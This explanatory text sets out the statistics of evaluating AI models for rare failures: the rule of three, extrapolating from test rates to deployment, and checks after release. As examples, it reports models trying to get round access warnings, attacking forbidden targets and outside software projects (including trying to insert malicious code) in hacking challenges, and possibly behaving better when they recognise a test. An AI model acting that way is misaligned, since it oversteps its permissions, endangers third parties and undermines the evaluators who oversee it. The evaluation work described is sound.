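Suppose a model completes 300 test trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any large number of trials n without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n (the rule of three). For 100,000 replayed conversations without a failure, the limit is 0.003%.

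The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and drawn at random from deployment. If the 300 trials are ten runs of each of 30 scenarios, and the model always passes or always fails a given scenario, there are effectively only 30 independent trials and the limit rises to about 10%. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles. If an evaluator wrote the scenarios, the 1% applies only to scenarios like those. The rate in deployment could be much lower if the scenarios were unusually hard, or higher if the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

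In OpenAI's replays of 54,218 coding tasks, for example, Astra had 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol had 73. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Neither model had a flag in the highest category, misbehaviour as part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, Astra's rate in that category is below about 1 in 18,000, but only for tasks like those of OpenAI's employees and only if the monitor would recognise such a plan.

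Finding an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new kind in their search of 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, finding none rules out a new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000, but it applies only if a single occurrence is enough for a new kind to be noticed.

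Even a very large replay will usually miss the rarest harms. It would take about 30 million replayed conversations without a catastrophic failure to bound the failure rate at one in ten million.

Staged cases, like the fraud example used earlier for audits, can give as tight a limit with far fewer trials. If one conversation in 100,000 contains evidence of fraud and a model handles 300 realistic staged cases without a failure, its failure rate in such conversations is below about 1%, which means fewer than one failure of this kind per ten million conversations overall. The estimate is only as good as the staged cases and the figure of one in 100,000. Williams and colleagues suggest a related approach for future work, in which researchers replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then weight the results to match normal use.

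### Extrapolating from past releases

When test cases don't come from deployment, an evaluator can still use the record of earlier tests. Suppose the evaluator wants to forecast the live failure rate of a fifth release, and the live rates for the past four were 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times their test rates. These ratios are invented, but their spread is slightly smaller than that of the real ratios for hateful content.

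Because the errors multiply, it is easier to work with logarithms. As powers of two, the ratios are −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.29. If such values follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next one is:

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n) = 0.5 ± 3.18 × 1.29 × 1.12 = 0.5 ± 4.59

Here n is the number of past releases, and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution that accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the true spread from only four results. Converting back from powers of two gives a ratio between about 0.06 and 34. If the new model fails 10 times per 100,000 in testing, the evaluator should expect between about 0.6 and 340 failures per 100,000 in use.

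That range is too wide for the test to be of much use in estimating the rate, even though no past forecast was wrong by more than a factor of four. Twenty past releases with the same spread would narrow it to between about 2 and 96. A more consistent test would narrow it further. If the four ratios had been 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5, the range would be 28 to 57. Those tests would all have underestimated the deployment rate by a factor of about four, but an evaluator can correct for a consistent error.

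All of these ranges depend on the next release resembling the earlier ones. They also leave out chance variation in the test itself. Ten failures in 100,000 trials are compatible with a true failure rate on the test of about 5 to 18 per 100,000.

### Narrowing the gap

One way to improve a forecast is to run tests that are increasingly close to real use and see where the results change. OpenAI's tests of Astra can be arranged roughly in this order, although OpenAI did not design them as a series.

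| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a forbidden target planted in very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an access warning at work | 64% | 19% |
| Caused harm in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the usual rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Severe misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better on every test, so the ranking seems robust. The rates differ too much for any of the first four to substitute for the last. They differ largely because the tests measure different behaviour and OpenAI deliberately made several of them difficult.

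The two workplace rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether the agent had instructions about when to ask for approval. Adding those instructions more than halved Sol's rate but barely affected Astra's, which shrank Astra's advantage from about 5.5-fold to 2.7-fold. Users normally get an agent with these instructions, so a test without them would have exaggerated the benefit of switching models.

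Checks after release are the only way to find out whether a forecast was right. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, replayed coding sessions suggested there would be more severe misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. This supports the forecast's direction and approximate size, at least within the company. However, such checks come after some of the harm has occurred. A restricted first release, such as OpenAI's internal release of Astra, provides real data while exposing fewer people.

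Robotics researchers face the same problem when they test a robot's software in simulation. One method is to run several versions both in the simulator and on the real robot, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of results. A high correlation justifies using the simulator to choose between versions, but it doesn't show that the simulated success rates are right. If four versions succeed 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time in simulation and 45%, 40%, 35% and 30% on the real robot, the correlation is 1 even though every simulated rate is twice the real one.

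An AI developer could do the same with several released models. The comparison of WildChat rankings with live rankings is close to this. The method needs models that differ enough to rank, and it can mislead if a new model exploits a flaw in the simulator that earlier models never found. The text-adventure simulator described earlier ranked agents almost correctly but recorded dozens of false successes for the weakest agent.

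These methods work best together. Tests of increasing fidelity can show which missing feature matters, correlations across models can show whether their ranking holds, and checks after release supply the ratios needed to estimate a range for the rate.

### When a simple test is enough

An evaluator doesn't need a representative sample to show that a behaviour can occur. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked outside software projects, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into them. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs.

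These results don't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, but they justify safeguards against it. OpenAI's test would not have revealed the problem, because Astra never attacked the planted target. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the Institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the runs are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones.

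A simple test can also serve as a warning. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI described its early replay estimates as mainly a check for worrying deterioration. Such a check must correctly show the direction of large changes, but an error in the estimated rate matters little if it only leads to further investigation.

Whether a forecast of the failure rate is precise enough depends on the decision. In the invented case, the evaluator expected between 0.6 and 340 failures per 100,000 uses. If the failure is a clumsy refusal and the company would tolerate 1,000, the simple test is enough to justify a release. If the failure is deleting a customer's data and the limit is 5, the same result can't justify one, so the company needs a better test or a smaller first group of users.
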